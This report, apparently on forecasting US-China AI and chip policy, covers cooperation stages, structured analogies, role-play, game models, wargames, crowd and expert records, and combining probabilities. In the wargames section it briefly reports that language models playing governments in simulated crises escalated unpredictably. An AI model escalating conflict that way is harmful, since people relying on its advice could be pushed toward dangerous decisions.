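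Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimates for the longest waits may be too high, because they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock's results aren't independent confirmation, since any mistake in the model affects both analyses. Nobody can score the estimate of 2 to 3 days, because we'll never see when those capabilities would have arrived without the delay.

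Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Anthropic may lose a large part of its lead over a competitor while the industry reaches dangerous capabilities at almost the same time. Their main disagreement is about China. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that an American slowdown could make the risk very small, and replies that this would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. That plan depends on China accepting a limit and keeping to it, and this kind of cooperation has the least evidence behind it.

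### What predicts each step

The table gives our estimates for cooperation between the United States and China. The last one assumes that a limit exists.

| Step | What best predicts it | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending | An official date and a wish to look responsible | Will both governments confirm by 31 March 2027 that they held an AI dialogue after 1 October 2026? | 85% |
| Signing | A vague text and no recent change of government | Will both publish a new written commitment on AI by the end of 2027? | 65% |
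| Opening a channel | Named officials and agreed procedures | Will both confirm by the end of 2027 that they have tested or used the incident channel? | 35% |
| Accepting a limit | A limit that costs both sides little, or a shared fright | Will both accept a measurable limit on training or releasing models by the end of 2027? | 4% |
| Complying | Inspection, and a penalty for cheating | Will inspectors find no serious breach in the first two years? | 50% |

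George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both governments may want to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. That would explain why talks can produce one agreement after another without getting closer to a limit on AI.

Attending a summit is weak evidence that a government will comply with a limit, because governments attend whether or not they intend to comply. Suppose China would attend 98% of the time if it were going to keep to a limit and 95% of the time if it weren't. Its attendance would then multiply the odds of compliance by 0.98 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03, which raises a 50% forecast to less than 51%. China attended all four summits but didn't accept a limit that anybody could check at any of them.

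Older agreements between the two countries are a better guide. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Chinese intrusions seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In January 2020 China promised to buy a specified amount of American goods and services over two years. It bought a little under 60% of that, partly because of the pandemic, though the targets were ambitious even without it. Neither case is similar enough to a limit on AI to give a reliable base rate, but together they are a reason not to put the chance of cooperation much above 50%.

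Outsiders could at least check the purchases in trade statistics. A limit on AI training would be harder to monitor, because a data centre doing forbidden training can look much like one serving customers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the US and China, to restrict the scale of training, and they make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other.

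Without written terms, the two sides may not agree on what counts as compliance. Under the unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, Washington was supposed to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and after the November chip rule China's foreign ministry accused Washington of acting against the two sides' consensus. Both complaints could be right, and because neither government had published the terms, no forecaster could have written resolution criteria for a question about whether either side had complied.

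## Working out what the rival will choose

China responded to two of five earlier American chip controls with new mineral controls within 30 days, so a forecaster can start with a 40% probability that it will do the same after the next one. The forecaster then needs a way to judge how the next case differs from those five.

People usually forecast a rival's choice by asking an expert. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested this on eight real conflicts in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004). They compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and the experts did little better than the novices or than guessing. The more confident forecasts weren't more accurate either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and 35 low-confidence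 ones 41%. That gap could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to trust an expert more for being confident.

People also advise forecasters to imagine themselves in the rival's position. Green's *Role Thinking* tested that advice with 101 forecasts of decisions in nine conflicts. Following it didn't improve accuracy, according to Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*.

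These tests may be a little unfair to China specialists. Green picked conflicts for his original experiments that participants were unlikely to recognise, so they couldn't use any knowledge of the people involved. Someone who has dealt with China's commerce ministry for years does have that knowledge. Still, the results are poor enough that an official should want more than a specialist's opinion.

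### Structured analogies

People who use analogies usually think of one striking case and stop there. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* proposes a stricter procedure. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates how similar each is to the present case, and matches its outcome to a possible outcome of the present one. An administrator then derives the forecast from the experts' answers. Experts should rate similarity before anyone discusses the outcomes, because people tend to find a case more similar when it ended the way they expect the present one to end.

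In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) found that experts using this method were right 46% of the time, against 32% for unaided experts. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Letting experts work together didn't help.

For example, a forecaster might ask how, by the end of 2028, Chinese companies will mainly make up for the computing power they lose under the November 2026 rule on rented chips. They could evade American controls or replace the rented chips with Chinese ones, or Beijing could bargain for relief. The table rates how similar four past cases are to this one.

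| Case | Similarity (out of 10) | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on Intel chips for Chinese military supercomputers, 2015 | 9 | Evasion |
| Western controls on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War | 6 | Evasion |
| Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers, 2019 | 3 | Replacement |
| China's rare-earth cutoff to Japan, 2010 | 2 | Replacement |

The 2015 case gets the highest rating because it involved the same two governments and a similar product. Washington stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to centres such as China's National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and CSIS noted that the university later used them to build world-leading supercomputers. The main difference is that a handful of laboratories then needed far fewer chips than China's AI companies do now.

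During the Cold War, the United States and its partners coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Like China, the Soviet Union was a military rival, but it was much poorer and traded far less with the West. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines. The machines gave the Soviet navy quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder for NATO to track.

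The controls' effect on Soviet chipmaking is less clear. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes a 1986 CIA report that put Soviet chips eight to nine years behind American ones. The CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a factor and mostly blamed Soviet production and management. Forecasters who cite the Cold War as proof that controls keep a rival behind are more certain than the CIA was at the time.

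Japan's 2019 controls covered three materials that South Korean companies needed to make chips. Kim (2024) found that Japan never restricted the exports, but that the announcement alone changed how the companies behaved. Their responses differed drastically between the three materials, which Kim attributes, using a model, to how much of each they had been buying from Japan. The companies could stockpile or buy elsewhere. A company that can buy elsewhere legally has little reason to smuggle, so the case gets a low rating.

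In 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese fishing-boat captain, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan mostly stopped for about two months. Scholars still disagree about whether Beijing ordered this. Japan later helped finance an Australian mining company to get rare earths from elsewhere.

Adding up the ratings gives evasion 15 points out of 20, or 75%, and replacement 25%. Bargaining gets 0%, which is too low because four cases are too few to rule it out. If the administrator gives each option 2 extra points, the forecast becomes 65% for evasion, 27% for replacement and 8% for bargaining.

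This result depends heavily on the ratings. With equal weights, evasion and replacement would have tied at 50% each before the extra points. Matching the outcomes also takes judgement. Japan released the captain before shipments resumed, so another expert could reasonably count 2010 as bargaining. The method probably fails most often when the expert lists the cases, because people remember those that produced a scandal or a crisis and overlook controls that a rival quietly obeyed or worked around.

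### Acting out the conflict

In a role-play, participants take the parts of people in the conflict and act out the dispute until they reach a decision, which is the forecast. The organiser repeats this with new groups and counts how often each decision comes up. According to *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2020), participants should read about their own role before they read about the situation, and the method works best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change. A rival's response to a new export control fits that description.

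The main test is Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, which compared role-play with unaided judgement and with forecasts by game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Green calls this kind of role-play "simulated interaction". The study used six real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a pay dispute in American football and a protest by artists over government funding. Participants read a description of a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, repeated the comparison on eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. The table also includes the 2007 results for analogies and unaided experts, also from eight conflicts.

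| Method | Right, six conflicts | Right, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Students' unaided judgement | 28% of 207 forecasts | 32% of 357 forecasts |
| Experts' unaided judgement | – | 32% |
| Game theorists | 37% of 99 forecasts | 31% of 102 forecasts |
| Structured analogies | – | 46% |
| Role-play | 64% of 158 forecasts | 62% of 105 forecasts |

Students played most of the parts, so the method doesn't need experts. The gap was even wider in older tests on five situations, three of which Green reused. In those tests, role-play was right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided experts in 16% of 172.

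The 158 role-plays covered only six conflicts, so the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts makes it look. But *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), a commentary by Armstrong, notes that role-play beat the other two methods in five of the six. If all three methods were equally good, a method chosen in advance would come first in at least five of six conflicts less than 2% of the time.

There are better reasons to doubt role-play. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Green and his co-author Armstrong. Each role-play in the 2002 study also needed about six people (933 participants for 158 forecasts), whereas one person could make a forecast using unaided judgement. And most of the conflicts were disputes between companies, employees or other small groups, which a few people in a room can imitate fairly well. A decision in Beijing involves ministries, companies and party leaders over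 several months, and American students playing Chinese officials may behave like Americans.

Green's paper also reports that executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played the managers of competing generators before a new market opened. The behaviour in the role-play was so different from what they expected that they ignored it, and a manager said later that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is one manager's recollection, but if role-play fails in government, a likely reason is that officials will throw out a result they don't like.

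To turn a role-play into a probability, the forecaster can treat it as a witness who is sometimes wrong. Suppose China has three options after a new chip control: new mineral controls, some other measure, or only a statement. If role-play picks the right option 62% of the time and splits its errors evenly, it picks each wrong option 19% of the time. A single role-play that ends in mineral controls then changes the 40% base rate as follows:

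odds = (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (0.62 ÷ 0.19) = 2.2, which is a probability of 69%.

If the role-play ends in anything else, the probability falls to 24%. Because these are governments, a forecaster might assume that role-play is right only half the time, in which case the first result gives a probability of 57%. Repeating the calculation for each of ten groups would be a mistake, because all ten read the same briefing and will share its errors.

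### Game models

A game model describes the players, what each can choose, and what each gets from every combination of choices. The analyst then works out each player's best choices, given what the others will do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a game model of export controls by Jiho Yoon and colleagues. In it, a government decides how strict to be, regulated companies bear the cost of complying, and a rival nation can evade the controls or innovate. Yoon and colleagues found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones allow persistent evasion. The best controls in their model are in between, with costs that companies can manage.

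A much simpler model shows where a result like this can come from. Suppose that with no controls, a rival imports 100 units of computing power and makes 10. The government chooses a strictness *s* between 0 (no controls) and 1 (no foreign chips get through at all). The rival wants as much computing power as possible and the government wants it to have as little as possible. The rival ends up with

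total = 100 × (1 − *s*) + 10 + extra domestic output.

In this example, the strictest controls (*s* = 1) add 80 units of domestic output, and the only unknown is how much weaker controls add. The increase might accelerate as controls tighten (80 × *s*²) if companies make little use of domestic chips until foreign ones are nearly gone. It might be steady (80 × *s*), or most of it might come early (80 × √*s*) if the first sign of controls frightens everyone.

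| Strictness | Total if the response accelerates | Total if it is steady | Total if most of it comes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 | 117 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the response accelerates, the half-strict rule is best for the government. If it is steady, the strictest rule is best. If most of it comes early, the half-strict rule is worse than doing nothing, because the government has provoked the rival into building its own chips while still letting it buy half of the foreign ones. The advice depends heavily on which version is right, even though the outcomes with no controls and with the strictest ones are the same in all three.

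Even if the response accelerates, a middle course is best only if the strictest controls would add more than 50 units. The model by Yoon and colleagues also includes compliance costs, which give a government another reason to stop short of the strictest rule.

The evidence doesn't settle which version is right. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, which fits an accelerating response, but South Korean companies reacted to Japanese restrictions that never came, which fits an early response.

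The evidence that controls produce some response is better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule on goods that could help China's military. Washington had planned to control 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review, so the study could compare Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with those that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries, while its research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

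Those are large effects, but a patent doesn't show that a company can make a working chip, and the study doesn't measure how much of the lost supply the companies replaced. It also covers only one rule, so it can't show whether the response would have accelerated under a stricter one. The controlled products also differed from the dropped ones, because military usefulness was the main criterion in the review.

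The 2007 rule is also the sort of case that an expert listing analogies would forget. Adding it with a similarity of 7, and counting it as replacement, lowers the raw forecast of evasion for the November 2026 rule from 75% to 56%.

Other models give the players different choices, so they suit different questions. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* has the United States move first and China respond, and emphasizes the hard trade-offs this forces on China. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a leading country that can share technology with a less advanced one while both spend on arms. In *Export Controls Game* (Yea, 2024), countries use export controls to balance security against economic benefit, with China restricting raw materials as the United States restricts chips. A forecaster interested in retaliation needs a model like Yea's, because a model that lets only Washington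 impose controls rules out retaliation by assumption.

Green's experiments come closest to testing accuracy, though they tested game theorists rather than any particular model. In the first experiment, the theorists were right nine percentage points more often than unaided students. But *Role Play Works* points out that only five of the six conflicts involved interaction between the parties, and in those five the theorists were right 28% of the time and the students 27%. Nearly all of the advantage must have come from the sixth conflict, where the averages imply that the theorists were right about 80% of the time.

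Green cites one study with more encouraging results, on price competition between electricity companies, in which game models explained behaviour better than models without strategy. The study suggests that game theory should forecast best when there are few players who know each other well and deal with each other repeatedly. Washington and Beijing arguably meet that description, but forecasters would still need to know what each side wants, which is hard. An American modeller in 2025 would probably have assumed that Beijing wanted as many Nvidia chips as Washington would sell, and so would have wrongly forecast Beijing's response on the H20 and the H200.

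### Wargames

In a wargame, people play officials in an invented crisis, and the organisers introduce new events each turn. This resembles role-play, but a wargame is usually meant to make the players think through a problem, and the organisers rarely check the players' decisions against a real outcome.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario from the Day After AGI series, run by the research organisation RAND. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. The participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, had to recommend to the president how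 to respond.

Participants' recommendations depended heavily on whether they believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about the safety of AI were more willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Participants also argued about whether the technical claims were true and how much time was left to act.

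This helps in writing forecasts by identifying what to ask about. After the exercise, an official could ask how long a leading developer's advantage has lasted in the past, or how quickly the government could test a company's claim. A game may also produce a response that nobody had thought of. Green's participants chose from a list, but an official facing a real rival has to write the list first, and if it omits the response the rival will choose, the later steps can't produce a correct forecast.

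The game doesn't give the probability of a Chinese response, most obviously because the participants were all advising the American president and the organisers had written China's decision into the scenario. A game with a Chinese team would still have too few runs. If four out of six groups chose retaliation, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 22% to 96%. A hundred runs would narrow the interval, but the rate would still describe how these players behave in this scenario, with events that the organisers chose because they were dramatic.

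AI models can play the parts cheaply enough to run a game thousands of times. In simulated crises where language models played governments, some escalated in ways that were hard to predict, though those models are several generations old. Running one model a thousand times is also a bit like asking one adviser the same question a thousand times. Researchers could test whether such games forecast anything by copying Green, giving the models real disputes that ended after their training data did and counting how often they reach the actual decision.

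### Which method to use

An official with one afternoon should use structured analogies. Four or five people can each list and rate cases in an hour or two, and they can work separately, since collaboration didn't improve the results. It's worth having somebody else search for obscure cases in the meantime. A small game model also takes only an afternoon, but it is best used to check an argument. If the case for a half-strict control depends on an accelerating response, somebody should have to defend that assumption.

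If there is a week or more to prepare the forecast, role-play is the better choice, and it has the strongest record when expertise is scarce. Ten runs would need about 60 people. They can be junior staff or students, as long as someone who knows how Beijing makes decisions writes the briefing.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for role-play, since an official can't tell 60 people about a control that hasn't been announced. Green had a milder version of this problem with a dispute over an investment at British Steel, and disguised the company without changing anything of substance. A professor who had worked there judged the description accurate. An official could disguise an export control in the same way, by inventing the countries and changing the product. The players could then use only what the briefing includes about the Chinese government, so a small group of officials with security clearance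 should also run the undisguised version. If the two versions usually end in different decisions, the forecast depends on something particular to China, and the official should find out what that is before trusting either version.

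## Choosing and combining forecasters

People using the same methods can still reach different probabilities, so an official has to decide whose forecasts to trust and how to combine them. RAND compared two kinds of group on whether China can make its own lithography machines, a question specialists disagree about.

### Experts and a crowd on lithography

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compared a Delphi panel with a crowd of forecasters. On a Delphi panel, experts answer separately, see one another's answers without names, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a famous one. The crowd came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Foretell's successor, where analysts, specialists and members of the public posted probabilities online.

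The crowd answered two questions between 22 October and 30 November 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) covered immersion machines, the best type of deep ultraviolet machine, which put water between the lens and the wafer. The crowd gave a 37% chance that China would make one able to process 140 wafers an hour before 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) covered extreme ultraviolet machines, and the crowd gave a 45% chance that China would make one able to process 90 wafers an hour before 2030. Prototypes didn't count, and both speeds are about half those of ASML's latest machines.

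The 2026 deadline seems to have passed without such a machine. In September 2025 SMIC was still testing immersion machines from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* concluded that Chinese efforts had "not meaningfully narrowed the gap". If the answer is No, the crowd's 37% forecast has a Brier score of 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast but worse than the 0.01 for a 10% forecast.

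The panel was slightly more accurate than the crowd and put more emphasis on how little time China had, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Both groups identified similar factors. But only one of the two questions has been resolved so far, and on that one any forecast between 0% and 36% would have beaten the crowd. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows the crowd at 25% in early November. If it had stopped there, it would have done better, with a score of 0.06.

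The crowd also had less reason to try hard, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative had announced that it wouldn't score either question. The panel differed from the crowd in both its members and its procedure, so a better result from the panel can't show which difference helped.

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*, a 1974 RAND report, advised against using the Delphi method until experiments had shown that it was scientifically sound. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the many experiments psychologists had run since then and found that Delphi groups beat a plain average of people's separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Their review is a better reason to use a Delphi panel than the lithography result.

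### Why lithography forecasts differ so much

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used the history of ASML and its customers as a base rate. Commercial development of extreme ultraviolet lithography began with an industry consortium in 1997, and TSMC was making 5-nanometre chips with it in 2020, 23 years later. If China's effort began in 2015, when Beijing made the technology a national goal, China would reach the same point in 2038 at that pace. If it began in 2021, when Huawei became central to it, the date is 2044. Starting from a Chinese prototype reported in 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

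Crowds have been far more optimistic.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RAND crowd, November 2024 | China makes fast extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030 | 45% |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | A factory uses a Chinese immersion machine in volume production before 2028 | 80% |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | A Chinese factory uses extreme ultraviolet light in volume production before 2033 | 90% |
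| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Chinese immersion machines make 7-nanometre chips commercially | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines make 5-nanometre chips commercially | 2037–2044 |

Some of the difference comes from the wording. A Chinese machine making 28-nanometre chips in 2027 would satisfy the 80% forecast from Metaculus without contradicting the AI Futures Project, which was forecasting when China would reach a much harder goal. The AI Futures Project also criticises a Metaculus question about when China will make a "fully functional" extreme ultraviolet machine, because a single prototype might count. Wording explains much less of the difference with the 90% forecast. ASML's customers used extreme ultraviolet light for 7-nanometre chips only a year before they used it for 5-nanometre ones, so an easier target doesn't explain the gap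 between 2032 and 2037.

Prominent experts disagree just as widely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects China to have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*). Another analyst estimates that China is 15 years from where ASML's customers were in 2019 (Tom's Hardware, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). Huang has a stake in the question, since Nvidia could sell more chips if Washington decided that its export controls were futile.

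The main weakness of the base rate is that it comes from a single company. China knows the technology works and can hire people who have built it, so it might go faster than ASML did. But ASML had the world's best suppliers of optics and lasers, and leading chipmakers helped to pay for its research. China's progress has been slow since the RAND crowd gave its 45% forecast. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, found that the prototype had still made no chips and that Chinese companies were aiming for about five deep ultraviolet machines a year, against ASML's 130. We now put the chance of fast Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030 at about 5%. Averaging that with the crowd's 45% would be a mistake, because the crowd answered two years ago and can't revise its forecast.

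### The crowd's record on the chip trade

RAND's crowd has a longer record on chips than these two questions. The programme has closed, but its RAND Forecasting Initiative archive preserves 298 scored questions out of 409 published. Six of them asked for a figure on Chinese chipmaking or the chip trade and offered five ranges, so equal odds would have scored 0.80 on each. One is the question about equipment imports in 2021, on which the crowd scored 1.05. These are the others:

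| Figure to forecast | Forecasting closed | Probability given to the right range | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | 1 March 2021 | 11% | 1.02 |
| China's share of the top five toolmakers' revenue, 2021 | 20 April 2021 | 44% | 0.43 |
| China's equipment imports, 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 53% | 0.31 |
| China's chip imports, 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 36% | 0.61 |
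| Number of chips made in China, 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 91% | 0.01 |

Forecasts scored much better on the questions that closed later. The three questions that closed in the spring of 2021 have an average score of 0.83, slightly worse than equal odds would have scored. The three that stayed open until the end of 2022 average 0.31. By then most of the year's trade figures were public, so forecasters were largely adding up what had already happened. An official deciding on a new control needs a forecast made before such figures exist.

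Some questions were also much easier than others. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many integrated circuit (IC) units will China produce in 2022?* (2022) included the previous year's output, 359 billion chips, and one of the answer ranges was 300 to 400 billion. The crowd did well on RAND's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) with less help, since it had to answer eight months before the year ended. It was badly wrong on RAND's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020), even though the period in question had only four months left.

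The RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd was good at predicting that nothing would happen, but worse at predicting that American allies would act. In *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022), it gave a 3% chance that SMEE would advertise a new lithography machine on its website, and SMEE didn't. It gave Japan a 51% chance of joining the chip controls by March 2023 and the Netherlands 12%. Both joined, so the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.77. Anyone who used the Dutch forecast to estimate how much foreign equipment China could still buy would have expected far too much.

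Two more questions were about what Washington would do, so they don't measure how well the crowd predicts a rival. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) asked how many of five companies would face new American controls in 2021. The crowd gave a 64% chance that none would, which was right, and scored 0.20. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), the crowd gave an 18% chance of a listing by 14 October 2020. It was right that a listing by then was unlikely, but Washington listed SMIC two months later.

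The questions in Metaculus' tournament on Chinese AI chips are closer to what an official wants to know. Forecasters gave at least a 95% chance that a Chinese company would place a large order for domestic AI chips, and a 50% chance that one would place a large order for American or allied chips. The second question resolved Yes, so the 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25. A third question, whether a leading Chinese model will be trained mainly on Chinese chips, is a better test of China's shift to its own chips, because a company can order Chinese chips and then use them only to run models it trained on Nvidia chips.

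### Specialists and generalists

Tetlock, whose test for question wording appeared earlier, spent about twenty years collecting predictions from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue, did better than the experts. People forecasting within their own speciality were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while the worse ones, whom journalists often liked to quote, explained everything with one big theory.

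From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies. After each year they picked the most accurate 2% of their volunteers and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters kept most of their advantage in the next year, when they should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Few were specialists in the subjects they forecast.

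Specialists are still useful for some questions. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which countries' borders would change. Technical knowledge probably helps with nuclear forecasts because a nuclear programme needs particular materials and machines and takes many years. Borders tend to change after wars and political collapses, whose timing specialists can't predict much better than anyone else.

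Forecasting progress in lithography is more like forecasting a nuclear programme, while forecasting retaliation is more like forecasting a border change, so an official might ask chip engineers about yields and machines, and ask people with good forecasting records whether Beijing will ban exports of a metal. The advice on retaliation fits Green and Armstrong's finding that experts did little better than novices at predicting decisions in conflicts. But nobody has tested this way of dividing questions on AI policy, and generalists still need specialists to explain, for example, that a machine on display in Shanghai may never make a chip.

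A forecaster's past scores are useful only if there are enough of them. Suppose one forecaster is better than another by an average of 0.02 on the Brier score, and the gap between them on a single question typically varies by 0.15. To be reasonably sure who is better, one would need about

(2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 225 questions.

The whole RAND archive has 298 questions. Ten questions about chips are enough to identify a very poor forecaster, but too few to rank two good ones. It is better to choose forecasters by their records across all subjects, as long as they are compared on the same questions. RAND's leaderboards do this by ranking people on their Brier scores relative to others'.

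### AI forecasters

AI models are now worth considering seriously as forecasters too. A fair test has to use events that haven't happened yet, because a model may have seen the answers to older questions during training. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench therefore continually gives models and people new questions. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which already outperformed the general public. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

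Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so the best ones are probably close to superforecasters on ordinary questions by now, and may be ahead. This is less certain for questions about how a rival will respond to a policy. FutureSearch's poor forecasts of when Fable would return are a small reason for doubt.

AI models can make many forecasts quickly and at low cost, which may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. In an afternoon, an official can ask a model for both halves of fifty conditional pairs, then ask each question again in different words. Few human experts would agree to answer so many questions. The answers can also reveal errors in the model's reasoning. If it gives a 30% chance of a mineral ban by June and 25% by December, the official can tell that something is wrong without waiting for December, because any ban by June is also a ban by December.

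In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of twelve models on 31 questions and compared them with the combined forecasts of 925 people. The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19, a difference too small to show which group was better on so few questions. The models leaned towards Yes, giving an average probability above 50% although slightly more than half of the events didn't happen. Combining their forecasts couldn't remove this bias because most of the models shared it.

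### Combining the numbers

Suppose four forecasters put the chance of a new Chinese mineral ban at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Their average forecast is 30%. If there is a ban, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, while the four individual scores average 0.525. If there isn't, it gets 0.09, while the individual scores average 0.125. Either way, the average forecast beats the average individual score by 0.035, which is the variance of the four forecasts. A group therefore gains more from averaging when its members disagree more, though its best member may still beat the average forecast.

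The median, 25% here, is safer when some members may be careless. Another method is to convert the probabilities into odds, multiply them together, and take the fourth root because there are four forecasters:

odds = (0.11 × 0.25 × 0.43 × 1.5)^(1/4) = 0.37, which is a probability of 27%.

The three methods give nearly the same answer unless one forecast is extreme. If the most sceptical forecaster says 1% instead of 10%, the average drops to 28% and the median stays at 25%, but the odds method gives 17%. That lower figure is right if the sceptic has excellent evidence for 1%, but not if they just picked a round number. The median is a sensible default for a group whose members' track records are unknown.

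Giving more weight to better forecasters helps, but past scores rarely justify large differences in weight. If four forecasts average 30%, and the forecaster with the best record said 60%, counting that forecast twice raises the average to 36%. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then moved the combined forecast away from 50%. Moving it makes sense only when the forecasters know different things. For example, four people who have each found a separate reason to expect a ban should together be more confident than any one of them.

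### When everyone has read the same report

Suppose the base rate of retaliation is 40%, and two analysts both raise it to 60% after looking at new evidence. The odds go from 0.67 to 1.5, so each analyst's evidence multiplies them by 2.25. If the two found different evidence, the official should apply both multipliers:

odds = 0.67 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 3.4, which is a probability of 77%.

If two forecasters both say 60% after reading the same newspaper article, there is only one piece of evidence and the combined forecast is still 60%. An official can't tell from the numbers alone whether the forecasters used the same source, so the official has to ask where the numbers came from.

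The same problem limits what a large crowd can do. If *n* people each typically miss by an amount *e*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

*e* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*).

Fifty-nine forecasters answered the question on China's equipment imports in 2021, and the spread of the crowd's probabilities implied a typical error of about $10 billion. If the forecasters' errors had been independent, their average should have missed by about $1.3 billion. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average should have missed by $7.1 billion, and a group of ten would have done almost as well, missing by $7.4 billion.

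The mean forecast was $33 billion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, but imports exceeded $40 billion, so the average was too low by at least $7 billion. Forecasters made their estimates before the 2020 figures were available, so they were all missing the same information. Some of the error must also have come from events in 2021 that nobody foresaw, which affected all the forecasts alike.

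Of the six questions with five ranges, the crowd favoured the wrong range on three, and the true figure was higher each time. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about chip imports in 2022, for example, the crowd favoured $380–410 billion, but the total was above $410 billion. The three errors are related, because many of the same people probably answered all three questions, and both China's stockpiling and a worldwide boom in demand for chips pushed trade up.

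Forecasters can also copy one another. RAND's site showed participants the current consensus and how far their own forecast was from it. That may help someone who has missed an important fact, but it also encourages people to move towards the group. In the forecasts on immersion machines, the group was moving away from the right answer. A Delphi panel has the same risk after its first round.

One remedy is to collect everyone's probability privately, let the group discuss their reasons, and then collect private probabilities again. Keeping both sets lets the official check later whether discussion improves the forecasts. It's also worth giving people different material at the start, so that one reads customs records, another reads Chinese ministry notices, and a third talks to toolmakers. Ten people with different sources are probably more useful than sixty who have all read the same think-tank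 report.

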